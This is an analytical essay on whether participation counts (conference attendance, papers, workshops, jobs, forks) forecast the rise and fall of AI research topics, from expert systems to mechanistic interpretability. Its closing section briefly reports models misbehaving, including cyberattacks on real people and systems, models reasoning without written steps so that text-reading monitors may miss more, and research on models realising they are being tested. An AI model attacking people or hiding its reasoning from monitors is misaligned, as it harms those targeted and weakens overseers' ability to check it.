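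Many of the people at the conference were not researchers. In AAAI's breakdown of the 1988 attendees, 14% were research scientists and 8% were deans, professors or teachers, while managers, engineers and programmers made up more than a third. Phillips cites a 1986 survey in which most financial executives were unenthusiastic about expert systems, but a significant number thought they couldn't risk staying out. A company that thinks this way will keep sending staff to conferences even if it doubts that the products work.

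A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen* quotes the opening of a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI", in which the speaker described "deep unease" among experienced researchers about inflated expectations. This was a better warning than the attendance figures gave four years later.

AI research held up better than the AI business. Submissions to the AAAI conference, which covered all of AI, were 9% higher in 1990 than in 1986, so using the falling number of exhibitors to predict them would have given the wrong direction. Liebowitz (1997), in *Worldwide Perspectives and Trends in Expert Systems*, reports close to 800 papers from about 50 countries at three World Congresses on Expert Systems held during the 1990s.

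### The neural network boom of the late 1980s

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of training neural networks with several layers. About 1,700 people went to a new IEEE conference on neural networks in San Diego in June 1987, and NIPS held its first meeting that November. By 1990 researchers had founded three journals on the subject.

These counts could not have risen before the boom, because nobody had organised the conferences yet. Researchers had held small meetings on neural networks in the mid-1980s, but a forecaster would have needed to know about them, and attendance at small meetings depends mostly on the organisers. Extending a trend line would not have helped either, because there was hardly any earlier data.

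The decline is even harder to see. NIPS published 90 papers from its 1987 meeting, 143 from 1990, 152 from 1995 and 152 from 2000. A straight line through the first five years would have predicted about 209 papers for 1995, so growth stopped early in the decade. But NIPS had a single track of talks and limited space, so the number of papers reflects the size of the programme more than interest in the topic.

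While the total stayed steady, researchers were changing methods. At the learning theory conference COLT in 1992, Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik presented the support vector machine, which separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. It became the best known of the kernel methods that most of Corfield's colleagues were using by 2006. In 2000 the NIPS organisers pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted.

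Counting the methods named in NIPS titles would therefore have shown the decline of neural networks in machine learning, though probably only as it happened. Counting NIPS papers would not have shown it. A count across all journals might not have shown it either, because neural networks stayed popular in engineering.

### GANs and diffusion models

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs) in 2014. NIPS hosted a workshop on adversarial training in 2016, and by late 2018 a public list of named GAN variants had about 500 entries. In 2019 about 900 teams entered a Kaggle contest to generate pictures of dogs. The workshop came before most of the papers, but the contest came after Klavans and colleagues had counted 964 papers in the GAN cluster for 2018.

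Participation in GAN research was still high when diffusion models became a serious rival. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had described diffusion models in 2015, using ideas from the physics of heat and disorder, but the images they produced were poor. Jonathan Ho and colleagues made the images much better in June 2020. In May 2021, two OpenAI researchers posted "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis". GAN researchers then had a plain warning, but it came from a test result rather than a participation count.

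The paper counts that Khanbayov and Kurban collected from five conferences show how fast diffusion models then grew.

| Year | Diffusion papers | Growth on previous year | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 128 | – | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 757 | 491% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 1,696 | 124% | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 2,101 | 24% | 10.6% |

Repository activity came before most of these papers. Stability AI and its partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and its code gained tens of thousands of GitHub stars within months. Submissions to CVPR 2023 were due in November, so an analyst who noticed the stars in September was ahead of the 757 papers of 2023. But the 128 papers of 2022 were mostly finished before the release, and much of the analyst's lead came from the ordinary delay between writing and publishing a paper.

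Extending a straight line through the previous two years' counts would have missed the size of the diffusion boom at first. There were almost no diffusion papers in 2021, so the line through 2021 and 2022 gives 256 papers for 2023, about a third of the actual number. The forecast for 2024 is closer, at 1,386 papers against an actual 1,696. The forecast for 2025 is 2,635, which is 25% too high.

That last error may matter most to a planner. The number of diffusion papers was still rising in 2025, but the topic's share fell for the first time. Part of the fall came from the 65% growth that year of ACL, a language conference with few diffusion papers. Without ACL, and assuming that all the diffusion papers came from the other four conferences, the share still falls from 14.6% to 13.8%. One year isn't enough to tell whether this is the start of a decline or a pause in a topic that has become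 standard.

### Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network that learns a 3D scene from ordinary photographs and can draw it from new angles. Researchers introduced the method in 2020. Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers with this label peaked at 31 at CVPR in June 2023. Their count probably misses many papers, since the computer-vision researcher Frank Dellaert had listed more than 50 on NeRFs at CVPR 2022.

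In August 2023 Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues presented 3D Gaussian splatting at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference outside the five that Khanbayov and Kurban studied. The method represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs and draws it much faster. About 38 papers at CVPR 2025 carried the new label.

Counts at CVPR 2023 could not have fallen in anticipation of the rival splatting paper, because it wasn't out yet. A trend line would also have pointed upwards. The better early signs were the paper's best paper award at SIGGRAPH and the speed of its published code.

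The 31 papers of 2023 and the 38 of 2025 each made up 1.3% of that year's CVPR papers. The two labels cover almost the same task, so interest in the task seems to have held steady while the method changed. It is also possible that some NeRF researchers moved to diffusion models instead, as Khanbayov and Kurban suggest. Either way, the change would have mattered little to a funder supporting work on "3D scenes from photographs" but a great deal to a doctoral student writing a thesis on faster NeRFs.

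### Why turning points are harder than rises

Growth usually continues for a while, so a forecaster who expects next year to look like this year will often be right once a boom has started. The same forecaster is wrong by definition at a turning point, which is when participation counts need to be useful. They often aren't, for several reasons.

Participation counts lag behind the decisions that produce them. Exhibitors book space months ahead and companies set travel budgets once a year, so attendance in 1988 partly reflects decisions made in 1987. Research changes direction even more slowly, because a doctoral student who has spent three years on a method will probably finish the thesis and publish from it even if a better method appears.

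People who have invested the most also tend to leave last. Phillips found that AI companies that moved early from Lisp to standard programming languages did better than those that waited. The ones that waited had products, staff and customers tied to Lisp, and kept exhibiting and hiring while their market shrank.

Another reason is that the rival often comes from outside the community being counted. Cheap personal computers undercut Lisp machines, support vector machines came out at a learning theory conference, and Gaussian splatting came from computer graphics. Someone counting that community's participants will see a rival's effect only when people start to leave.

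The total number of participants is also a slow measure because it mixes arrivals with departures. Suppose a topic starts with 1,000 people.

| Year | Join | Leave | Total at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 1,450 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 1,450 |
| 4 | 100 | 250 | 1,300 |

Newcomers decline from the second year, but the total doesn't fall until the fourth, so an analyst who counted only newcomers would have had two years' notice. For expert systems, the closest thing to a count of newcomers is the number of seats sold at AAAI's tutorials, which were aimed at people new to the subject. Yearly figures from 1984 to 1992 might show whether newcomers fell before the total did. The 1988 figure suggests that they hadn't fallen by then.

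AI has also had very few busts to learn from. Our World in Data's attendance series for the main AI conferences runs from 2010 to 2025, a period without an AI winter, so a model trained on it would have no examples of a field-wide decline like the one that followed the expert systems boom.

### Too many reviews

Publication records may contain a sign of decline that participation counts lack. In *What's next?*, Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023) forecast the popularity of 125 topics, most of them in the life sciences, five years ahead. They measured popularity as a topic's share of the year's publications in PubMed, a biomedical database. Their model used each topic's past share, patents, and the balance between review articles, which summarise earlier work, and original research.

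The forecasting method, trained on earlier years, correctly predicted the direction of change in later years 88% of the time. A baseline was right 70% of the time because most topics rose. Predicting the size of the change was harder. The best model accounted for 45% of the variation in percentage change (R² = 0.447), while a baseline that used only the topic's past value accounted for almost none (R² = 0.004).

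The 88% accuracy doesn't show how well the model predicts declines, which a planner worried about busts needs to know. If 30 topics in 100 fall and the model makes 12 mistakes, it might predict all 30 falls and wrongly predict 12 others, or it might miss 12 of the 30.

Ofer and colleagues found that declining topics have an excess of reviews. Popular topics attract many reviews anyway, so the useful measure is the ratio of reviews to original research. When a topic is growing quickly, original papers increase faster than reviews. As it matures, researchers have more to summarise and less to discover, and the topic often stagnates or declines. The reviews don't necessarily cause the decline. The ratio can mislead in an emergency, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a surge of original papers kept the share of reviews low.

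They also picked out topics they expected to change direction, using only information up to 2017. MRI and antibiotics were among those that did. This is the closest their study came to forecasting turning points, but the test was lenient. A topic counted as reversing if its change from 2017 to 2022 was in the opposite direction to its change from 2016 to 2017, and a single year's change can be noise.

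The results probably make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are for other reasons too. Ofer and colleagues chose topics that are still active today, so they probably left out many that died. They used a language model to turn each topic's name into numbers for the forecast. It was trained on text up to 2018, so some information from later years could have entered earlier forecasts. Forecasts were also less accurate for topics that were not in the training data, and an AI planner would often need forecasts for such topics.

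Review counts may be a poor sign of maturity in AI. PubMed leaves out conference proceedings, where most AI research appears, and the main AI conferences accept few reviews, so an analyst would have to count survey preprints instead. Surveys of AI topics can also come very early. The two long surveys of language model agents appeared in 2023, before most of the papers on agents, so a simple count of surveys would have marked the topic as mature.

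AI tools have made surveys much easier to write. In October 2025, after a surge in submissions, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking surveys that no journal or conference had already accepted, so counts from before and after that date aren't comparable. A rising ratio of surveys to research papers is still worth testing as a warning sign on older topics. An analyst could compare the ratio for GANs and for reinforcement learning in each year from 2016 to 2021. If the sign works, the GAN ratio should have risen first.

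### The booms that never came

All four episodes are famous because they became big, so a fair check also needs topics that people expected to grow and that didn't.

In October 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton described capsule networks, which are built from small groups of units that record whether part of an object is present, along with its position and angle. Hinton had helped start the deep learning boom, and the press covered the idea widely. Within weeks programmers had posted their own versions on GitHub, and the most popular gained thousands of stars.

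Capsules never became a large topic at the leading conferences. One reason was their mixed results in the original paper, where they did very well on handwritten digits but had an error rate of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best ordinary networks were below 4%. Capsules were also slow, and two Google engineers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, explained in 2019 that existing chips and software were poorly suited to running them. Stars reflected curiosity about a famous researcher's idea, and the error rate was a better guide to what other researchers would do with it.

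Japan's Fifth Generation Project, an older case, began in the early 1980s with government and industry money and aimed to make AI a reality by 1992. Phillips writes that it alarmed American companies and helped draw funds into AI, but that fears of Japanese superiority turned out to be unfounded. Counts of the laboratories and companies that joined, or of the programmes other countries started in response, would have shown a strong rise in participation.

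Selection also affected Khanbayov and Kurban's results. They based their warning criteria on five famous surges, and the criteria fitted all five, but only 27% of the topics flagged in 2022 went on to triple.

The estimate of lead time has the same weakness. In the five surges, one to three years passed between a topic's first appearance at scale and its growth across several conferences, with an average of about two. A forecaster who used that average would have given up too early on deep learning, which took about five years.

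## Should a funder or researcher follow the counts?

The best-scored forecast of AI topics comes from four warning criteria that Khanbayov and Kurban applied to 2022, using only papers. Nobody seems to have scored competition entrants, workshop submissions, job postings or forks the same way. The criteria can therefore stand in for a reasonably good participation count, to show who would gain from following one.

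### What is a 27% hit rate worth?

Of the topics that met the criteria in 2022, 27% tripled their paper counts within three years, compared with 13.5% of all topics. A planner who chooses ten topics that met the criteria can therefore expect about 2.7 of them to triple, compared with about 1.4 of ten chosen at random. Of the 152 topics that failed the criteria, 11 tripled, so the expected number among ten of those is about 0.7.

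Whether the flags are worth following depends on how much a planner gains from a surge and loses from a false alarm. The criteria flagged 19 topics that surged and 52 that didn't, so backing flagged topics pays on average if

19 × gain from a surge > 52 × loss from a false alarm

The gain must therefore be at least 52 / 19 = 2.7 times the loss. For unflagged topics, the same calculation gives 141 / 11 = 12.8.

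| Gain from a surge / loss from a false alarm | Flagged topics | Unflagged topics |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.7 | Avoid | Avoid |
| 2.7 to 12.8 | Back | Avoid |
| Above 12.8 | Back | Back |

The criteria change the decision only in the middle row, where a surge is assumed to gain the planner five units and a false alarm to lose one. Ten flagged topics then gain about six units on average, while ten random topics lose about two. In the bottom row, a planner would back every topic if the budget allowed, but should still start with the flagged ones if it is limited.

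A doctoral student usually picks one topic, and a flagged topic has a 73% chance of not surging. The loss may be small, though. Federated learning and offline reinforcement learning were false alarms, but their paper counts still reached 2.5 and 1.6 times their 2022 levels, respectively. A thesis on either would have found readers. Missing a surge also does little harm, because a student needs only one good topic.

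A funder can spread the risk by funding several topics. If topics surged independently, ten grants on ten flagged topics would have a 4% chance of including no surge, compared with 24% for ten random topics. In practice one boom lifts several related topics, so a funder should expect more years with no surge, and more with several, than if topics surged independently.

A government analyst who has to warn ministers about new technologies may care most about misses, and the criteria missed 11 of the 30 surges. If each topic takes a day to review, the 71 flagged topics, which contain 19 surges, would take 3.7 days per surge. The other 152 would take 13.8 days per surge. An analyst who must find every surge has to review both groups, so the flags only determine which topics to review first.

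A participation count would help all three if it removed false alarms. If it removed 20 of the 52 and kept every surge, precision would rise from 27% to 37%, and backing flagged topics would be worthwhile once the gain from a surge was 1.7 times the loss from a false alarm. Nobody has shown that any of the four counts can remove false alarms this way.

### Growth is not the same as worth

These sums count a surge as a gain, but a topic can attract many papers without being important or a good place for one more researcher to work. Gracia, whose sealed forecasts also use a tripling rule, warns that the rule measures neither scientific truth nor clinical or commercial value. A fashionable topic can pass it if enough people write about it.

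Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers to follow growth by choosing a topic that meets their criteria for recency, acceleration and spread, and that has clear founding papers. Someone who joins such a topic will probably find shared code, standard tests and colleagues to learn from. Jobs are also likely, as AI's growing share of computer science faculty advertisements suggests. The evidence for the rule is weaker, because Khanbayov and Kurban derived it from past successes.

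Workshop proposals on a popular topic seem to have had worse odds of acceptance at ICML in 2026. Neu and Paquette (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, report 247 proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier. At least 60 had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and many of those shared the same aims and even the same invited speakers. Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful of them, to leave room for other subjects. Eight accepted titles mention agents, which would be an acceptance rate of 13% for the 60, compared with about 19% for the remaining proposals. The comparison is rough because a title can mention agents without using the phrase that the chairs counted.

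The case for neglected topics starts from diminishing returns. Suppose the total value of research on a topic rises with the logarithm of the number of people working on it. The value the next person adds is then inversely proportional to that number. If two topics matter equally and one has 100 researchers and the other 1,000, a newcomer adds ten times as much to the smaller one. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a similar argument when it advises people to look for important problems that few others work on.

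The logarithm is an assumption, and it probably fails for very small topics. The first few people may achieve little until someone builds the software and data they all need, so a topic with five researchers may offer a newcomer less than a topic with 50.

Rahkovsky and colleagues ask whether the work would reach its goals in reasonable time without a funder's money. If a topic is about to boom anyway, the answer will often be yes. They also note that growth may not be a funder's priority. Japan wants robots that can help care for old people, so its main funder of academic research may support robotics regardless of the forecast.

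The two arguments conflict less while a topic is still small and more once everyone else has noticed its growth. The criteria exclude any topic with more than 300 papers a year. World models, one of the flagged topics, had 40 papers in 2025, or 0.2% of the total.

Students probably have more reason than funders to follow growth in participation, because they depend on the jobs and tools that other people create. A funder can pay for tools, data and jobs in a neglected topic, and may have more effect there than in a growing one.

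### How well have funders chosen?

Gracia checked whether the topics that appeared in the most grants from eight research funders became champions, meaning that their papers tripled within three years to at least 100 a year. For each funder and each year from 2017 to 2022, he took the top 20 topics, or all of them if there were fewer than 20. All the topics were in biomedicine and came from the pool of candidates that his own detector used.

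Rahkovsky and colleagues studied AI, but they compared funding with forecast growth rather than actual growth. Their formula predicted extreme growth between 2020 and 2023 in 161 (26.8%) of 600 research clusters. They counted a funder as taking part in a cluster if it supported a larger share of the papers there than in its median cluster, so each funder took part in about 300 clusters.

| Funder | Biomedical topics that became champions (Gracia) | AI clusters with a forecast of extreme growth (Rahkovsky and colleagues) |
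|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation | 35.8% | – |
| European Commission | 35.8% | 21.9% |
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | – |
| Wellcome (British charity) | 28.8% | – |
| French National Research Agency | 27.4% | – |
| US National Science Foundation | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 20.8% | 30.0% |
| Gates Foundation | 20.8% | – |
| European Research Council | – | 36.2% |
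| National Natural Science Foundation of China | – | 30.7% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | – | 26.7% |
| Chance | 22.3% | 26.8% |

Most of Gracia's results are close to chance. Each funder named at most 120 topics, so the margin of error is about eight or nine percentage points either way, and wider for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which named only 46. Only UK Research and Innovation and the European Commission were clearly above 22.3%. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative scored 34.8%, but with so few topics its true rate could be barely above chance. Gracia also found that most of its successes belonged to one family of methods for studying single cells.

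The true rates could be higher, because Gracia's program counted a grant only if its title or description contained the topic's exact name, and applicants often describe their work in other words. This affects new topics most, since an early grant may predate the name. For example, Wellcome funded work on the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* before it was renamed *Clostridioides difficile*, and a search for the new name misses those grants.

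Matching errors can also produce false successes, as with one Chan Zuckerberg grant that counted only because a topic happened to share its name with a county. Nobody has yet checked a sample of the matches by hand.

Gracia's detector listed 63 different champions, and grants from the National Institutes of Health had already named 56 of them, typically almost five years earlier. But the agency's grants had also named a great many topics that never took off. Public funders spread their money widely, so an early grant from one of them is weak evidence that a topic will grow.

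Ranking topics by their total number of grants may also be a mistake, because long-established topics accumulate the most. When Gracia counted only grants from the previous 24 months, the champion rate rose from 28.8% to 34.5% for Wellcome and from 35.8% to 44.2% for UK Research and Innovation. The Gates Foundation's rate stayed at about 20%.

The National Science Foundation took part in about 105 AI clusters with a forecast of extreme growth, against 80 expected by chance, so it leaned towards topics that looked promising in 2020. This doesn't show good judgement about the future, because the formula's average critical success index for AI clusters in past tests was only 19%. Rahkovsky and colleagues also identified funders from the acknowledgements in papers, and most papers don't acknowledge any.

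The European Commission came last among the six funders in AI and joint first in biomedicine. These rankings are a reason not to credit any funder with a general talent for spotting growth, though they don't contradict each other, because the two studies covered different fields and used different methods. Gracia also points out that funders don't aim to maximise the number of papers on a topic.

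### Mechanistic interpretability in four counts

Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to explain how neural networks compute their answers by finding their internal parts and working out what each one does. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers with this label in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. These papers' share of all papers at the five conferences rose from 0.11% to 0.19% and then 0.51%, so the growth is not just a by-product of bigger conferences.

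"Interpretability" was one of the surges that the criteria missed in 2022, because the label was too old to count as new. Its papers went on to grow 4.4-fold. Mechanistic interpretability met the criteria in 2025 partly because researchers had given some of this work a newer name.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, but some of that increase could come from growth in the conferences themselves. If the five conferences grow by 58% in 2026, as three of them did, and by 38% in 2027, the topic will have about 218 papers even if its share stays the same. Reaching 300 would require its share to rise by a little over a third.

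**Workshop submissions.** The topic had its first dedicated workshop at ICML in July 2024, before the jump to 100 papers. Forecasters want that kind of lead, though papers had already doubled that year and one new workshop is weak evidence. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the second, at NeurIPS in December 2025, drew more than 600 people. The third, at ICML in July 2026, received more than twice as many submissions as the second.

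There are two reasons to discount some of that increase. A noticeable share of the 2026 submissions looked like low-quality work by AI agents, which can now run experiments and write something that resembles a paper. Interest in workshops was also growing generally, with workshop proposals to ICML rising by about 65% that year and NeurIPS reporting a significant increase.

The rules also affected who submitted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) said the NeurIPS edition had an "Expanded Scope" and would take any work that helped people understand models, so that edition's count is hard to compare with the 2024 one. For the next edition, the workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invited papers already accepted by the main ICML conference and papers under review at NeurIPS.

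The workshop's deadline was 8 May, two days after the NeurIPS deadline, so the same paper could easily be counted in both. The workshop count was a lagging indicator for papers that ICML had already accepted.

**Competition entrants.** The nearest equivalent is a series of hackathons, in which people build a small project over a weekend. *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* was scheduled for 5 to 7 June 2026 and let people enter alone or in teams, with submissions through itch.io. An analyst could count the projects at each event, but a weekend project is a much smaller commitment than a workshop paper. The count would probably measure how many beginners want to try the topic, which could still be useful.

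Counts of open roles would fluctuate a lot because few organisations hire for this work. OpenAI had roughly 50 research openings in early 2026, so three new interpretability jobs would have been 6% of the total. To get a usable trend, an analyst would have to collect postings from laboratories, start-ups, charities and universities every month and read the descriptions to classify them, because many such jobs have titles like "research scientist".

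An analyst counting repository forks would first have to choose the repositories. For interpretability, an obvious choice is TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the activity inside a language model. Forks of teaching material would inflate the total. For example, ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, publishes its interpretability exercises on GitHub, and students who fork them may never do research on the topic.

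Only the paper count has a ready yearly series. The evidence from workshops is consistent with this, but a series for hackathons, jobs or forks would have to come from someone who had been recording them since about 2023.

### When a growing topic changes its aim

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction. Its long-term aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by splitting the network into interpretable parts and describing how they work together. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

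Part of the reason is that newer models write out less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so people who monitor a model by reading its text may miss more. Models have also misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been making progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

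The total counts could not have shown that Anthropic's team was moving away from the original goal of mechanistic interpretability. Submissions more than doubled that same year. A paper that explains one small circuit in a network and a paper that uses the network's activity to catch a lying model can both carry the label "mechanistic interpretability" and go to the same workshop.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move earlier. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December that over the past year they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and checking their progress with experiments. Papers on the topic almost quadrupled that year. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether a model realises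 it is being tested.

Anyone who read these texts had plenty of warning that Anthropic was changing direction. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the July 2026 workshop around the debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". By May 2026 Anthropic's interpretability page had a section headed "An evolving approach", which contrasted the early work on mapping mechanisms with a growing use of the methods on real models. Even these signs came after the teams had begun to change, because people usually announce a new direction once they are following it.

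A more detailed count might have shown the shift. An analyst could sort the accepted papers from all three workshops into those that try to explain a mechanism and those that test a method on a safety problem. If the second group's share rose from a fifth to a half, the change would be clear even while the total was growing rapidly. But the analyst would have to know to look for that distinction, and would most likely have learned it from the researchers' own posts. Job descriptions might show the change sooner, since a laboratory that wants to build monitors has to advertise for people who can build them.

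How much the change matters depends on who is planning. A funder that wants models to be easier to understand could support either kind of work. A student who started a thesis in 2024 on splitting networks into interpretable parts may find that two of the best-known employers in the field now want different skills, even though every count the student checked was rising.

A funder who favours neglected topics might see a drop in participation as a reason to fund the work. If the large laboratories put fewer people on full explanation, a grant for it may make more difference than it did in 2024. The funder would still have to weigh why the laboratories left, since the next team would face the same difficulty that put them off.
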